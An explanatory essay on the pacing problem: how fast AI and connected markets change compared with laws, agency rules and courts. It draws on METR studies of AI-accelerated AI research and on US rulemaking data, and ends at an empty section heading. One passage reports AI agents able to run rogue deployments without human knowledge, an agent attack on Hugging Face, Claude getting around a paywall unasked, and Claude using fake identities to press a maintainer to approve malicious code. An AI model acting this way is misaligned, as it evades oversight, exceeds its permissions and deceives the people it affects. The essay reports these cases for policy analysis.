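# Can governments keep pace with connected technology markets?

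## What does it mean to say that technology outruns government?

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. People have said this about the internet, genetic testing, drones and, most often now, artificial intelligence. A new product can reach millions of people in weeks, while a statute usually takes years, so people worry that the market a rule was written for may be gone by the time the rule is in place.

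Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, is supposed to have said that high tech runs three times faster than normal business and government runs three times slower, which puts the gap at roughly nine times. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told The Washington Post in 2011 that he had heard the remark at a dinner in 1995. Schmidt was complaining about a summons to Congress, and he concluded from the remark that government should not get in the way. L. Gordon Crovitz repeated Grove's remark in a Wall Street Journal column, and two blogs, one by HKO and the other Never Yet Melted (2011), copied out the passage.

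Nobody in that chain measured anything. Grove's remark, as Schmidt tells it, was a quip, with no unit and no sample of "normal" firms. But it does show what a measurement would have to look like. If an ordinary manufacturer brings out a new product generation every three years, a high-tech firm would do so every year, and a government would need nine years to replace a rule.

### Clock speed and connected markets

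Charles Fine, a management scholar at MIT, defined the idea more carefully in his 1998 book *Clockspeed*. An industry's clock speed is how often it completes a cycle of change, such as a product generation. Aircraft makers are slow, with designs that stay in production for decades, while computer makers are among the fastest. The same measure works for public institutions, where the cycle might end in a new statute, a new agency rule or a final judgment. Its advantage over Grove's ratio is that anyone using it has to say which cycle they mean.

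Comparing the speed of technological change with the speed of rulemaking can mislead. A phone maker that releases a new model every autumn does not necessarily raise a new legal question each time, and a speed limit still works when engines improve. The important measure is how often a technology changes in a way that makes an existing rule wrong or useless, but that is much harder to count.

The gap should be widest in connected technology markets, meaning those where products gain value from links to other users, data or software, and sellers can update them for everyone at once. Examples include social networks, phone operating systems and AI models that run in a company's data center. A change to a social network's feed can reach every user overnight, while a new brake design reaches drivers slowly, as they replace their cars. If an update is faulty, the firm can send out a fix just as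 quickly.

### Two versions of the pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation." He also pointed out that regulators have traditionally asked whether a product is safe and whether it works, while new technologies raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement that fall outside those tests. Even an agency that acts quickly could lack the authority to address those questions.

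In *The Laws of Disruption*, the consultant and writer Larry Downes described how the gap between technology and law affects users, who post music files and click through license agreements without knowing whether what they are doing is legal. His general law, which Adam Thierer quotes in The Bridge (2018), is that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally."

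Downes's law is a stronger claim than Grove's, because Grove's ratio would leave government slower by a fixed multiple, while under Downes's law the multiple keeps growing. If a technology doubles in power every two years and a legal system manages one reform a year, then after ten years the technology is 32 times as powerful and the law has had ten reforms. After twenty years, the technology is about 1,000 times as powerful and the law has had twenty reforms. But technological power and legal reform are not measured in the same unit, and a thousandfold fall in the cost of sending data does not require a thousand times as much telecommunications law. Downes's law is more convincing as a warning that technology will surprise legislators. When something doubles repeatedly, the last doubling adds more than all the earlier ones together, so a legislator who drafts for today's product will badly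 underestimate the one on sale when the law takes effect.

The complaint is also old. In 1994 John Perry Barlow, an early campaigner for internet freedom, wrote that law adapts "at a pace second only to geology," a line recorded in Elon University's collection of internet predictions. Three decades of similar warnings could mean that the problem is real and chronic, or that societies cope with it better than those giving the warnings expect. Thierer leans toward the second view and thinks we will muddle through. Downes mostly welcomed the gap because it leaves innovators alone. The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield gives an account in which law can keep up, and lawyers and judges often wait years on purpose because ruling too early would be a mistake. He still warns that the gap will grow unless the overhaul of law begins now.

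The Microsoft antitrust case, a standard example of technology outrunning government, is weaker evidence than it looks. Thierer writes that the US Justice Department's attempt to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s became moot because the market moved first, when Firefox and Chrome emerged as rivals to Microsoft's browser without any help from regulators. But Microsoft settled the case in 2001, and the settlement's restrictions still bound the company when Firefox came out in 2004 and Chrome in 2008. Those restrictions may or may not have helped the new browsers, so the dates alone cannot show that the case came too late to matter.

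### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that speed is only part of the difficulty. To prevent a harm, someone must know about it while the technology that causes it can still be changed, and Collingridge thought this was seldom the case. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Thierer discusses this passage in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018).

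Control gets harder because constituencies gather around a technology and want it to continue, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma. Some companies deliberately speed this up. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Srivathsan Karanai Margan describes firms that enter a business where the law is unclear or hostile, grow as fast as they can, and then use their customers as a lobby. He calls this model "too big to ban" and gives the ride-hailing company Uber as the leading case.

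Thierer regards the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem. That seems too quick. Suppose that a harm becomes knowable K months after launch, that the technology becomes entrenched after E months, and that a government needs D months to act once it knows. A measure arrives in time only if

K + D < E.

Most complaints about slow government are about D, which a faster government would lower. But if K is larger than E, even a government that acted overnight would be late, and the only remedies left are to slow the spread of the technology or to act before the evidence is available. (Real entrenchment is gradual, so E is a simplification.) Connected markets shorten E because adoption is so fast. They may also shorten K, since firms watch their users constantly, although the firm then learns of the harm well before any regulator does.

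### Where the time goes

Response lag is the time from a change in the market to the moment a public measure takes effect. It has four parts. Recognition lasts until the responsible officials see that a response is needed, and decision lasts until they adopt one. Implementation covers the guidance, staffing and grace periods before the measure binds anyone. Effect is the further time until people change their behavior. Economists divide the delay in fiscal and monetary policy in much the same way.

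The European Union's AI Act shows all four. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write an essay, debug a program and summarize a contract, according to Tekla Emborg's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by Emborg's figures it reached 100 million users in two months.

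The European Parliament was drafting duties for the models underlying ChatGPT by May 2023, about five months after its release, so recognition was quick by this measure. The decision took roughly fifteen more months, as negotiators fought over the models into December 2023 and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Implementation took another twelve, because the duties on providers of general-purpose models applied only from August 2025. As adopted, the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine those providers for a further year. The date of the effect is the hardest to determine, because a company may change its conduct in anticipation of a duty or wait until the first penalty.

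That makes about 32 months from the product's release to a binding duty, and the EU was lucky to have a bill in progress that it could amend. The total also depends on the starting date. OpenAI's GPT-3, which could already handle many different tasks, came out in 2020, before the Commission had published its proposal. If we count from then, recognition took nearly three years and was the longest stage.

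Margan points out that regulators often wait on purpose, because early rules can stifle a technology and many promising inventions fail before anyone needs a rule for them. A grace period also gives firms time to comply. But delays that made sense for slow industries carry over to fast ones.

### Late, short-sighted or divided

People who say that governments cannot keep up with technology may mean that governments react late, that they look only a short way ahead, or that public bodies have goals that conflict with each other and with those of the firms they oversee. Writers often treat these problems as one, but each needs a different remedy.

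Response lag is how late a government acts, and its planning horizon is how far into the future it counts costs and benefits. A government can do well on one and badly on the other. In August 1971 President Richard Nixon froze wages and prices across the United States with immediate effect, using authority that Congress had given him a year earlier. The response was fast, but it held down inflation ahead of an election without removing the underlying pressure, and prices jumped once the controls came off. Making a short-sighted government faster may just mean that it makes its mistakes sooner. The Dutch planned much further ahead after the North Sea flood of 1953. They spent more than four decades building the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers, and set the protection standard for the most populated part of the coast at a flood expected once in 10,000 years.

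Conflicting goals are a separate problem. The European Commission was drafting rules for AI while also investing billions of euros in AI research. Emborg mentions the money to reassure investors who fear legal uncertainty, but it also means that the Commission had reasons both to promote AI and to restrain it. Firms have their own aims, and some of them benefit from slow government, as Schmidt said fairly openly.

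### The argument in full

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Amodei writes that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now produce most of the software at the leading AI firms, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. He grants that slowness is often good, because governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.

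Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 illustrates the Collingridge dilemma from a developer's point of view. Anthropic, the company he runs, expected serious dangers but could not say what form they would take, so it backed laws that required disclosure and little else. He thinks detailed rules would have aimed at the wrong things, as Anthropic had already seen with its own voluntary safety policy. When a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, he says, 95% of the compliance effort can easily go to items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. If the developer of the technology cannot write a good list early, a legislature probably can't either. Amodei now says the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and wants mandatory outside testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and a government power to block unsafe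 releases.

He has a stake in the debate. A forecast of very rapid progress is good publicity for a company that sells AI, and Anthropic intends to spend substantial money promoting its own legislative proposals. But he is asking for a power that governments could use on his own products, although rules that bind every rival can suit a firm that expects to pass the tests. He also doesn't think government is too lax everywhere. New drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he fears that regulators there will delay the benefits of AI.

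Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows:

1. Products in connected technology markets change within weeks or months, and the changes reach most users at once.
2. The harms that would justify a rule often become clear only after wide use.
3. Wide use makes control expensive, because customers, firms and investors come to depend on the product.
4. A public measure usually takes years to pass from recognition to effect.
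5. Short planning horizons and conflicting goals keep governments from making up for this delay by preparing in advance.
6. So public measures will often arrive after control has become expensive, and some of the harms in the meantime will be serious and hard to reverse.
7. Governments that want to avoid this must act faster, write rules that adapt without a new law each time, or slow the technology.

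The second premise is not true of every harm, since people foresaw some dangers of AI years ahead, if only in outline. The fourth has exceptions, such as Nixon's freeze. The sixth matters most, and whether it holds depends heavily on the product. Delay in regulating photo filters does little harm, but it could be very harmful for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

The options in the last step can overlap. Amodei's testing regime would give officials standing authority, so they would not need a new statute for each model, and each release they blocked would slow one product. Emborg prefers to start with faster oversight, which she considers less controversial and more clearly within the EU's control. One of her proposals would let the Commission amend the AI Act's list of high-risk uses by itself. She accepts that this would weaken democratic legitimacy somewhat, though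 Parliament and the member states' governments could still veto a change. She would also explore an emergency brake on the most capable systems.

Governments can also accept the lag, as Downes would often have them do. Thierer would accept it in part, leaving much of the work to industry standards and informal agency guidance, but he concedes that some technologies could do enough damage to need real oversight.

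## Why do connected technology markets change so fast?

Accepting the lag is sensible for some products and dangerous for others, depending partly on why the market changes fast. Economists identified several causes before most people had heard of the internet, while studying telephones, video recorders and keyboards. AI adds another cause, because current models now help to build new ones.

### Network effects

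A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as other people join. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one. Ten subscribers can form 45 pairs of callers and a hundred can form 4,950, though most of those pairs will never want to talk.

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro gave the standard analysis of network effects in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). A product can become more useful as more people use it, either directly, as with telephones, or indirectly, as when a popular computer attracts more programs. In their model, buyers choose according to how large they expect each network to become, and these expectations can be self-fulfilling. If people expect a messaging service to win, they join it and it wins, but the same service could have failed if they had expected it to fail. This is one reason such markets can change little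 for a while and then shift suddenly.

Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with rivals', even when compatibility would leave society better off. So a government that wants rival networks to connect should expect opposition from the market leader.

### How a few early customers can settle a market

Economists say a technology has increasing returns when each adoption makes the next one more attractive. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that when such technologies compete, small accidents early on can decide which one everyone ends up using.

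In a small version of his model, two messaging apps, A and B, are equally good. Half of all customers lean toward A and half toward B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. Each customer values the app they lean toward at 10 points and the other at 8, plus one point for each user an app already has. In a tie, customers take the app they lean toward.

| Customer | Leans toward | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Users of A and B afterward |
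|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 4 and 1 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 5 and 1 |

The sixth customer leans toward B but picks A. From then on, A's lead can only grow, so every later customer also picks A. If customers four and five had leaned toward B, either A or B could still win the market.

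This market tips once one app leads by three customers. In a quarter of cases, the first three customers all prefer the same app and the market tips immediately. On average it takes nine customers, and by the twenty-first the market has tipped in about 94% of cases. Each app wins half the time, so nobody can predict the winner beforehand.

If a regulator wants to keep B in the market, one extra point for B would be enough at the sixth customer. A hundred customers later, A has 105 users and B has one, and B would need 102 extra points to win back even a customer who leaned toward it all along. This illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, in which a small intervention is enough only while the winner is still unknown.

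Real markets are usually less extreme. The benefit of another user tends to shrink as a network grows, and people often use two messaging apps at once. Facebook overtook Myspace despite starting with far fewer users. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the most famous supposed case of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, arguing that the evidence for a better rival layout was poor. Arthur's model shows that chance can determine the winner, but not how often this happens.

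Network effects seem fairly weak in AI models themselves. A chatbot doesn't give you better answers just because your friends use it, and a software company can often switch from one model to another without much work. That probably makes developers release new models faster, since they can't rely on customers being locked in.

### Copies, updates and data

Once a firm has written a program, another copy costs almost nothing. A carmaker that wants to double its sales needs more factories, while a software firm may only need to rent more servers. AI is a partial exception. A trained model is cheap to copy, but each answer takes time on expensive chips, so the supply of chips limits how much people can use the model.

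Updates remove another delay, because a firm doesn't have to wait for customers to choose one by one, as they do in Arthur's model. When it updates a service that people already use, it makes the choice for all of them, and many won't notice.

Firms also learn quickly from their users. A search company can show a new ranking to 1% of visitors, see which results they click, and keep the change if it works, whereas a car company may wait years to find out how a new part wears. More users supply more data, which can improve the product and attract still more users. The returns fall off as similar data accumulates, so a company may learn a lot from the tenth search for a rare disease but very little from the millionth search for tomorrow's weather.

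### Models that help to build models

AI developers use their own models to develop new ones faster. To improve a model, researchers think of a change to its design or training, write code to test it, run the experiment on many chips and interpret the result. Models now write much of that code. If a better model makes this work faster, the next model arrives sooner and can speed up the work again.

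Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that AI has greatly increased how much code the company's engineers produce. The amount a typical engineer added to the company's software each day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models started to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures lines of code, not their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit METR, calculated from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

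METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also studied Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the new rate was 1.9 times the old one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic's models had made about as much progress in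 one year as they would have made in two at the old rate.

The estimated doubling depends on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. It also depends on when the analyst assumes the acceleration began. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives an example from Anthropic's own figures in the spring. If the acceleration is assumed to start with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it is assumed to start one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four.

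METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computation used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR took no payment and disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. Without the redacted evidence, readers have good reason to believe in some acceleration, but weaker reason to believe in a doubling or in the 80% estimate.

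If the pace has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.) Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and chips for experiments, and a simple model treats them as equally important:

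rate of discovery = √(labor × experimental compute).

With the same chips, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to roughly ten after accounting for researchers finding the easy ideas first. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

The same formula shows why a runaway loop is not certain. To quadruple the rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the original labor even if ideas did not get harder to find. Better models might supply that labor, since a company can run many copies of them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within that time. But METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the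 most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life."

### How quickly do the models improve?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled programmers to complete a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of speeding up a tool for testing financial trades by rewriting parts of it to run on graphics chips, which takes human programmers about eight hours. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could do tasks that take people about two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks that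 take them around three hours.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the trend. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives shorter doubling times for later starting dates. The last two columns below are calculated from these doubling times, and 32 months is the time from ChatGPT's release to the EU's first binding duties on general-purpose models.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in 32 months |
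|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | about 30 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | about 170 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 2,000 times |

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, because the old set gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The last column doesn't show a thousandfold increase in danger.

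Other measures also show acceleration, though not always from the same cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That might be a one-time gain. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's findings at Anthropic count against a slowdown so far.

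New models now come out faster than outsiders can test them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and by late September it had reached Opus 5.5. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it sometimes skips a model. Since May it has warned that its tasks are too short to reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

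Even finding a comparison group has become hard. METR tried to repeat an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers but reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026).

### The experts were late as well

A government can't respond to a change its advisers haven't noticed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

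Some forecasts of AI progress were far too slow. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 94% by September 2026.

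Todd's main explanation is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so forecasters chose a rate between the old trend and the new one. If so, the misses are closer to one shared mistake than to a dozen separate ones, and they don't prove that experts will always underestimate progress. Some forecasts also overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described an explosive takeoff in AI over about the next two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

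There is also evidence of people failing to recognize change that has already happened, as well as failing to forecast it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup, since the companies had been saying as much for some time. Anthropic may have been slow as well. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled progress, and the company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's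 public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

If specialists with access to the data recognize a change months late, a ministry that relies on published surveys will probably be later still.

### Invention and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think all this measures the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organizations start using the products and change how they work. Invention may be very fast, but benefit and harm mostly come with adoption, which takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Hospitals and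 banks have extra reasons to go slowly, since their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators already watch them.

On this view, when a model's time horizon doubles every few months, the time a government has to act does not shrink at the same rate, because laws have to keep pace with hospitals, schools and offices, which change slowly enough for a legislature to follow.

Much of the evidence on ordinary work supports the view that people overrate how fast workplaces change. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters expected, but about 94% of tasks were still done without it. As of October 2026 there were no large effects on GDP or employment. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known public predictions by August, and the only one to come true was about a gold medal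 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The sample is tiny and the claims were deliberately attention-grabbing, but the results fit the same view.

Software is an exception, as METR's reluctant developers show, and AI companies are the biggest exception. Anthropic can use its newest model in its own research without persuading a cautious customer, retraining a distant workforce or waiting for a regulator. Using AI to develop better AI matters most for the speed of AI progress, and there the inventor is also the first adopter, so the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe nearly disappears.

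Some dangers also arise before a technology is widely adopted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Several incidents in 2026 also began in testing or internal use, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny lists two from Anthropic. During an internal statistics project, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. These cases don't show catastrophic harm. The institute says it has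 found no evidence of real-world harm from its test, and Anthropic says Claude reached no individual voter records.

How much time governments have therefore depends on the risk. Job losses, biased hiring software and bad medical advice spread as organizations adopt AI, so governments may have years to deal with them and can learn from the early adopters. If the risk is that one firm will dominate, the critical time is the early stage that Arthur described, when a small lead can still grow or disappear.

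The risk of misuse depends more on how quickly capable models are released than on how widely they are adopted. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs access to only one capable model, even if most offices have yet to use AI. New models arrive every few months, so a safeguard that takes two years to adopt would miss many of them. For an AI system that escapes its developer's control, the time to act may come before release, when the company first uses the model internally. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists, and the fullest public account of one company's internal progress is a report from which that company removed most of the key evidence.

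## How long do laws, regulations and court cases take?

Even when officials recognize a problem in time, most of the delay in responding may still lie ahead. They can pass a new law, write a regulation under an existing law or take a company to court. Regulations are the easiest to time because agencies write so many of them, and researchers have studied American regulations most closely.

### How long US agencies take to write a rule

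A US agency usually makes rules by a procedure called notice and comment. It publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, answers the important ones and then publishes a final rule. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews most agencies' significant rules before the agencies publish them. The public part of the process has clear dates, but the start of the work is harder to date because staff may study a problem for years before anyone formally opens a file.

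In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tried to time the whole process for 16 major or otherwise significant rules. GAO randomly picked four rules from each of four agencies, all finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The average rule took just over four years, counting from the agency's best estimate of when work began. The averages below come from GAO's figures for each rule.

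| Agency | Years before the proposal | Years from proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

The slowest rule, on the labeling that tells doctors how to prescribe a drug, took nearly 14 years. The fastest, on online forums for shareholders, took eight months. The median was about 3.4 years, lower than the average because a few rules were very slow. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all agencies or all rules, and four rules are too few to judge any one agency. About 62% of the total time passed before the public saw a proposal, so measuring from the proposal leaves out much of the delay.

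GAO found much longer times at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety rules. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. They took 93 months on average (seven years and nine months), with a range of 15 months to about 19 years. The average rose from 70 months for standards finished in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s, when OSHA finished only ten. OSHA had been working on a standard for silica dust since 1997 and issued it in 2016.

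Officials and outside experts blamed the delays on extra procedures, shifting priorities and the strict standard that courts apply to OSHA's evidence. Congress or a court set deadlines for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 months for the other 49. Deadlines probably help, but they may not account for the whole difference, because Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

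GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that 76 significant rules at the Federal Aviation Administration took a median of about two and a half years, counting from the formal start. Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) examined economically significant rules, roughly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Rules finished in 2015 had taken an average of 3.4 years, and those finished in early 2016 had taken 3.8. The usual average was 2.4 years, according to the group's press release, *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016).

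Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation and wants to show that the process is broken. Its yearly averages also depend on which rules agencies happen to finish. If an administration clears out a pile of old rules in its last two years, the average goes up even though nobody has slowed down. (Agencies can move faster in an emergency, and GAO counts 55 rules that they expedited in response to COVID-19.)

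### Has procedure ossified rulemaking?

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity gave the best-known explanation of why agencies write rules slowly. He argued that since the mid-1970s courts, presidents and Congress had each added requirements until rulemaking "ossified." If a judge can strike down a rule because the agency ignored an important objection, the agency learns to answer objections at great length and may avoid writing rules at all. McGarity noted that in the early 1960s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally needed one or two years to turn a proposal into a final rule. By 1992, he thought an average rule might take five years.

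Most scholars of administrative law accepted this thesis, largely on the strength of case studies. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2010), of the University of Wisconsin, tested it with data from every active federal rule-writing agency and concluded that the results "largely disconfirm" it. The median time from proposal to final rule was twelve months, according to The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking's efficiency*.

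The Yackees also checked whether rules that faced extra procedures took longer. White House review was associated with faster completion for the vast majority of rules, which agencies finished within 21 months, and with extra delay only for the few that took much longer, according to law professor Cary Coglianese's *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). The Yackees speculate that agencies pay more attention to a rule when they know the White House will look at it.

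In a second test, Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) compared rules from before and after the procedures accumulated, using 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. The department issued over 50% more rules a year after 1975 than before, and it finished almost the same share of its proposals. But it took longer to do so. Before 1976 it finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them, while afterward it finished only 65% in that time and needed about two years to reach 90%.

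The Yackees think this is tolerable. Only 17 of the rules took five years or more, and the department was explaining its decisions better. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the service now replied to public comments. In 1959 it could change a regulation with a one-sentence explanation that it had considered all relevant matters.

In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), Richard Pierce, one of the ossification thesis's main defenders, replied that the Yackees had tested the wrong thing. He admits that he and others had stated the thesis too broadly. He writes that it applies to the hundred or so economically significant rules a year, while most rules are neither controversial nor expensive. The Yackees also measured time only from the proposal. Pierce cites a study of 90 EPA rules by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, in which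 the agency spent an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. GAO's four EPA rules happen to show the same split.

Pierce applies that ratio to the Interior Department and turns the Yackees' two years into six to eight. That seems too high for a typical rule, because the department had finished about 90% of its rules within two years. If a rule takes one year after the proposal, the same ratio gives a total of less than four years. A rule on park signs also probably doesn't need as much preparation as one on toxic emissions.

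The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both can accept that an ordinary rule usually takes a year or two after it is proposed, and that important rules can take far longer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, came close to this position when it called ossification "hardly a government-wide problem." As Pierce and the Yackees both recognized, no large study had timed the most important rules from start to finish by 2012. A rule on frontier AI would surely be important, so the times from GAO and the EPA study are a better guide to how long it would take than the Interior Department's times.

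Courts may also strike down a finished rule. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) describes how state attorneys general now routinely sue over the rules of a president from the other party, often in front of judges they expect to be sympathetic. Revesz ran OIRA for the last two years of the Biden administration, so he was defending many of these rules. The Supreme Court has also made rules easier to challenge. Since 2022 it has required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a sweeping new power, and in 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

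New administrations also try to undo their predecessors' work. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel recent rules by a simple majority, so the Biden administration pushed to publish its priority rules by about April of its last year. A new president would have about 39 months to meet the same cutoff. The average rule in GAO's sample took just over four years, so it would miss the cutoff even if work began on inauguration day.

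### How far AI moves during one rule

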